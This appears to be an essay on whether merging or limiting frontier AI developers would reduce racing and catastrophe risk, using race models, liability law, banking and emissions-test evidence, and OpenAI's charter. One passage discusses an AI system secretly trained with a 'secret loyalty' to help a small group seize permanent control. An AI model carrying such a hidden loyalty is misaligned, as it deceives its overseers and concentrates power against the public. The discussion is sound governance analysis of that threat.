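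That one percent could still make a company very careful if the danger is great enough. In Gan's model, the benefit needed to justify another month of delay falls to the discount rate when there is only one developer. A lone developer therefore chooses the pace that a common rule would set for three. The risk of catastrophe is still about 6 percent, because the company would lose more than it gained by delaying further. Gan's calculation leaves out everyone else's losses, so the public would presumably want a lower risk.

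Liability law could make companies count more of the harm without any mergers, but only up to the amount they could pay. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, note that a company may give too little weight to a disaster that would cost more than it could pay. In the example, a company worth 33 units can pay for an accident that does 20 units of harm, so strict liability would make it count all 20, whether it had two rivals or nine. For the catastrophe, liability adds nothing, because the company would lose everything anyway. A merger helps a little in that case, because the merged company has more to lose.

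Askell and her co-authors, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, also ask why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, even though they too gain from reaching the market early. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make those companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. The drug industry has many firms, so consolidation is evidently not the only way to make caution rational.

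### Racing after a national merger

In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53 percent when the number of racing developers drops from three to two, which supports the second premise. But the model has no foreign rivals, and half of the ten developers within about six months of the frontier are Chinese. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google merged, there would still be eight developers in that group, and anyone could still download the open-weight models.

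The merged company might at least have a longer lead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives this as a reason for a US national project to absorb friendly ones, which could provide "more breathing room". Gan's equations allow a rough estimate of how much. A developer that would normally take 18 months to get through takeoff takes T months if it has m times as much computing power, where

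2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83/√m

The square root is there because doubling the computing power in this model speeds up research by only about 40 percent.

| Equal companies merged | Length of takeoff | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0 months | – |
| 2 | 14.4 months | 3.6 months |
| 3 | 12.5 months | 5.5 months |
| 5 | 10.3 months | 7.7 months |

A project formed from three equal American companies could therefore wait five and a half months and still finish when the separate companies would have. However, if China responded by merging its five frontier developers, it would gain 7.7 months, and the American lead would shrink by about two months. These figures assume that the companies within each country have equal computing power and would each have needed 18 months alone, but the country with more companies to merge has more to gain.

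Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson discuss this possibility in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note. They add that a single project might be slower because of bureaucracy and fewer new ideas, and that China might try harder to steal its models or hold it back, for example by blockading Taiwan. A government that created the project to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a longer lead. This last objection seems the most serious, because a longer lead reduces the competitive disadvantage of restraint without ensuring that the project will choose it.

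### When the lead matters more than the count

In *Racing to the Precipice*, when capabilities are public, the number of teams doesn't change the risk of disaster for a given lead. In the fierce setting, the risk is 90 percent if two teams are 0.1 apart in capability, but 20 percent if the best of ten teams is 0.8 ahead.

Two mergers that each reduce n by one can therefore have very different effects. Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly level in November. If they merged, the leader's advantage over its nearest rival would grow from almost nothing to the gap with Google, which was six weeks to three months in October. If Meta and Amazon merged, the leaders would be no further apart, and the new company might catch up with them.

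How much a longer lead helps depends on how decisive a head start is. Askell and colleagues cite work on races with no finish line, in which a leader has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows. In Gan's contest, though, a one-year lead would only slightly reduce a developer's reason to hurry. A developer a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has only a 55 percent chance of winning the prize. Gaining another month would improve those odds enough to add 2.1 percent to its expected value, compared with 2.5 percent if all three were level.

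Dilution, too, depends on how evenly the industry's profits are divided. A company with 55 percent of the profits and nine small rivals takes more of the industry's losses into account than a company that splits the profits equally with one rival.

### Fewer parties to an agreement

The third premise is easier to accept. Eight developers form 28 pairs that have to trust each other, and ten form 45. If the United States and China each had one project, there would be only one pair. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help companies cooperate: high trust, large shared gains from cooperating, large shared losses if nobody does, little to lose if others don't reciprocate, and little to gain from cheating. The number of companies isn't on the list, but it affects several of the conditions.

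Companies gain little from abandoning safety restraint if being first isn't worth much. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that later entrants often do better than pioneers, because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If this were true of frontier AI, even ten developers would have little reason to race.

Two national projects would need only one agreement, but it would be between governments. Katzke and Futerman warn that a national race to superintelligence could itself lead to conflict between great powers. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a single global project, which could balance development against safety research without the risk of being overtaken. Such a project would require perhaps unprecedented cooperation between states, and it could become powerful compared with any one of the countries that created it.

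### Profits attract newcomers

Hadshar and Davidson's simple rule for the fourth premise is that if revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, a second project can enter, take half the revenue and still cover its costs.

New entry can undo a merger, as in the earlier Cournot market with A at 120. Suppose each firm also has a fixed cost of 800. Three firms each earn 900 before that cost, so they make a small profit, and a fourth stays out because it would earn only 576. If the three merge, the merged firm earns 3,600 before the fixed cost. A newcomer can then enter and earn 1,600, and a second can follow and earn 900. The market is back to three firms, two of them new. The monopoly would last only if the fixed cost were more than 1,600.

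Training costs may rise enough to keep new developers out. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, describe fierce competition among AI developers but also economies of scale that may concentrate the market. This complicates the case for consolidation, because if entry becomes too expensive, the number of developers will probably fall without mergers, and if it doesn't, a merger may reduce competition for only a few years. Those years could still be valuable if they included the most dangerous period.

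A government could keep newcomers out by licensing only a few developers. Wioletta Dziuda, an economist who co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, suggests in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that policies could limit the number of competitors and support those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and progress. Incumbents would like such a policy even if they cared nothing about safety, since it would protect their profits. One way to judge a company's proposal is by whether it would slow that company down too. A limit on entry alone leaves the incumbents free to race one another. A government could instead limit every developer's speed without excluding anyone.

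### Do profitable firms take fewer risks?

A merged developer would have more future profit to lose, and economists have studied whether having more to lose makes banks more careful. Suppose a bank can take a gamble with an even chance of earning 30 or destroying the bank. Its depositors don't object, because the government insures them. If the bank's charter, meaning its right to stay in business, is worth 50 in future profit, the average gain is 15 and the average loss is 25, so the bank declines. If competition cuts the charter's value to 20, the average loss is only 10, and the bank takes the gamble.

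Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested whether this could explain the trouble in American banking in the 1980s. The working paper (Keeley, 1988) used data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Keeley found that banks with more market power held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that these depositors considered those banks safer.

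The economists John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló challenged this view in a 2005 paper, *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*. They argued that banks with little competition charge higher interest, which leads borrowers to take more risk. For example, a borrower who needs 100 might choose between a project that returns 120 for certain and one that has an even chance of returning 130 or nothing. If the borrower repays nothing after a failure, the safe project is more profitable at 5 percent interest, earning the borrower 15 compared with an average of 12.5 from the risky one. At 15 percent, the risky project is more profitable, earning an average of 7.5 compared with 5. Their paper was theoretical, so it didn't overturn Keeley's findings, but it showed that less competition doesn't always make banking safer.

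Both mechanisms could apply to AI. A company that expects decades of profit has more reason to protect itself than one that is running out of money. But a rival's catastrophe could destroy those profits too, which weakens this reason for caution. And if a merged company charged high prices, some customers would switch to open-weight models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

### Cheating on emissions tests

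Competition can also lead firms to break rules that protect other people. In New York State, private garages test cars for excessive emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28,001,355 tests at 11,423 of these garages. Garages with more competitors passed a larger share of cars, and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

To check whether garages in crowded areas had simply tested cleaner cars, Bennett and colleagues compared two kinds of test. Cars built before 1996 had tailpipe tests, which a mechanic could fake, for instance by testing a different car. From 2004, newer cars had a computerised test that read faults recorded by the car. Competition increased leniency much more for the cars whose results were easiest to fake, which is hard to explain by differences in how clean the cars were.

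Each additional competitor, up to the sixth, made garages more lenient, though by less each time. If AI is similar, going from four developers to two would improve behaviour more than going from ten to eight. New garages were also more likely than established ones to respond to competition by being lenient. This makes the entry problem worse, because a merger that attracts newcomers could replace experienced developers with ones that have less reputation to protect.

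Other evidence points the opposite way. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) reports that firms under competitive pressure tend to spend more on safety and have fewer injuries. *Competition and Anomalies Redux* (Huffman, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) studied car dealers who had to choose between two bonus contracts. The dealers chose the less profitable contract 20 percent of the time, and those who did lost an average of $18,453 a year. They made this mistake much less often when they had more competition.

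These results are compatible if competition makes firms pay closer attention to whatever earns or costs them money. A dealer loses money by choosing the wrong contract, and a company usually pays something when its workers get hurt. But a driver is happy to pass an emissions test, while other people breathe the exhaust. Competition should discourage a developer from selling an AI agent that deletes its customers' files. It does much less to discourage a developer from selling a model that helps hackers attack strangers, especially if customers prefer a model that refuses fewer requests.

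### Which practices survive a merger

Even a lasting merger may leave the less careful developer in charge. Suppose three developers have equal numbers of customers and hazards of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, for a total of 0.30. The most careful and the least careful merge, and the new company keeps one developer's model and safety practices.

| Practices the merged company keeps | Total hazard if danger comes from having the model | Total hazard if danger comes from its use |
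|---|---|---|
| The careful developer's | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| The careless developer's | 0.25 | 0.40 |

If the danger comes from use, and the careless developer's practices survive the merger, the total hazard rises by a third, because the merged company has twice as many customers and those practices now apply to two-thirds of the market. If the danger comes from having the model, one fewer model reduces the hazard whichever practices survive, but the reduction is three times as large when the careful ones do.

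### Should there be just one Western project?

The most extreme form of consolidation would be to merge all Western laboratories into one. Hadshar and Davidson think this would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, although they stress how uncertain they are. They expect a merger to reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps only modestly, because government regulation could also reduce it and teams within the merged project might still compete.

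A single project wouldn't have to sell its best systems to keep up with rivals, so it could reserve them for its own use. It would probably also work more closely with the US government. No competitor would have both the expertise and the motive to expose misconduct, so it would be easier to hide that an AI system had been trained to serve a particular person or group (a "secret loyalty"). Hadshar and Davidson fear that these conditions could help a small group seize permanent control. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers a related scenario in which a few AI companies come to dominate much of the world economy, and sees competition policy as a critical safeguard.

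Supporters can reply that the government could build in checks and balances, or let many companies adapt and sell the project's models. Hadshar and Davidson answer that these arrangements would be set by policy, so a very powerful project might get rid of them, whereas companies with real competitors have to compete to survive.

The disagreement depends heavily on how dangerous AI is. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10 percent. If the risk is 8 percent, a merger that halves it is a mistake if it adds more than 4 percentage points to the chance of an equally bad dictatorship. If the risk is 75 percent, as in Gan's main scenario, a merger that halves it could add up to 37 points and still be worthwhile.

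It isn't clear that one project would be harder to steal from, either. If three developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of losing their weights, there is about a 14 percent chance that at least one does. A single project would have only one set of weights to guard and more help from the government, but it would be a more attractive target. If that raised its chance of theft from 5 to 15 percent, the merger would not have reduced the risk of theft. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a centralised project without enough caution and security may damage national security more than the present arrangement does.

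With a single project, worried employees could also no longer leave for a competitor, as they can now. Amodei says that companies copy safety practices partly because they lose recruits to rivals that have them. Companies can also check one another's models. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* describes one such plan. A single project could hire outside auditors instead, but few of them would have recent experience building a frontier model.

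Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the choice between them. They suggest, among other things, keeping several projects but requiring a central body's approval before any of them trains a much more capable model. Such a common rule would provide much of what people hope to get from a merger without giving one organisation all the most powerful systems.

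### What a larger field adds to restraint

A larger field has benefits, but not all of them make one developer's restraint more valuable. For example, more developers may try more approaches to safety. If each has an independent 20 percent chance of finding an important method, the chance that at least one does is 36 percent with two developers and 89 percent with ten. In practice the difference is smaller, because developers read the same papers and hire from the same universities.

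Better safety methods lower everyone's risk, but they don't necessarily make it more useful for one developer to wait. In Gan's model, when safety research becomes 10 percent more productive, a month of delay removes slightly less hazard (2 percent less at racing speed). Each month of research removes a larger fraction of the remaining danger, but less danger remains. Developers may also use the extra safety to go faster. When Gan made safety research 25 percent more productive, the developers sped up, and the risk fell from 75 to 66 percent. It would have fallen to 63 percent if their speed had not changed.

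Competition on reputation can increase the value of restraint, at least to the developer. If a delay costs a company 3 units but persuades customers worth 1 unit to leave its rivals, the net cost is 2, whereas a monopolist has no rivals to win customers from. Restraint only attracts customers if they can tell which company is more careful, and Askell and colleagues doubt that they can, since even experts struggle to measure how safe a complex model is. Published tests and outside audits would therefore help a careful company more when it has competitors.

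Having several developers protects against a dictatorship. That may be the best reason to keep more than one, but this protection doesn't reduce what a developer loses by waiting or stop the others from taking its place.

### Founding a careful competitor

People who worry about AI sometimes respond by starting another frontier developer. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 as a counterweight to Google, and some of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic in 2021. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, argues that the split between the two companies led to something like a race. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the AI boom might not have come so quickly without their rivalry. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopted safety frameworks much like Anthropic's, and they might have taken longer to do so if Anthropic hadn't existed.

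Whether a more careful newcomer lowers the total hazard depends on where the danger comes from and how its rivals respond. In an example, two developers each have a hazard of 0.10, and a third enters that is twice as careful. If the danger comes from having powerful models, the newcomer adds 0.05 to the existing total of 0.20, so the total rises unless its example leads the others to cut their own hazards by more than 25 percent. If the danger comes from use and the newcomer takes a third of the customers, the total falls from 0.20 to 0.17 if its rivals stay as careful as before. The newcomer then lowers the total unless the extra competition makes its rivals more than 25 percent more dangerous.

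The founders' own judgment is a poor guide because, of the many people who could start a careful laboratory, those who do will tend to be the ones most confident in their own caution, as in the unilateralist's curse. Commercial pressure may also change the company later. Joining an existing careful developer avoids adding another competitor, although it can still intensify the race if it helps that developer catch up with the leader.

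A government might make a better newcomer than a private company. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that cautious public entry improves welfare in some circumstances. A public project that puts safety before speed may encourage private developers to be more careful. According to UChicago News, Switzerland is pursuing something similar. Rivals would have more reason to believe a public project would stay slow if its funding didn't depend on winning the race.

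### OpenAI's promise to step aside

A developer can also reduce n by leaving the race. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project if that project was safety-conscious, shared its values and came close to building AGI first. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

Assisting a rival under the charter has an important advantage over simply stopping, because the developer's staff and chips would help a careful company. When a developer shuts down, they go to whoever pays the most, which may be a careless company. If OpenAI gave all its computing power to a company of equal size, the earlier formula suggests that the company would gain about 3.6 months. That is more than the gap between the top three American developers, and the company could spend the time on safety.

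With more rivals, OpenAI's promise is more likely to apply but would achieve less. If each rival has an independent 20 percent chance of meeting the conditions, the chance that at least one does rises from 20 percent with one rival to 87 percent with nine. OpenAI's withdrawal would end the race if it had only one rival, but if it had nine, the company it helped would still have eight competitors.

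The trigger would also be hard to apply in a close race. When the leaders are only weeks or months apart, several projects could have a good chance of success within two years, and OpenAI could always claim to be just as close. It would also have to admit that a competitor was careful enough to deserve its help.

OpenAI's new principles, published in April 2026, omit the promise, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in August, so its status is unclear. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) does expect periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. But he doesn't state what would trigger this cooperation or commit OpenAI to stop competing.

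Altman also writes that it would be much better for many people to hold the power of superintelligence than for a handful of companies to control it. This is a reason to be wary of the old promise to step aside for one project, since doing so would make that project more powerful. It is a weaker reason for OpenAI to keep racing, because OpenAI would be one of those few companies.
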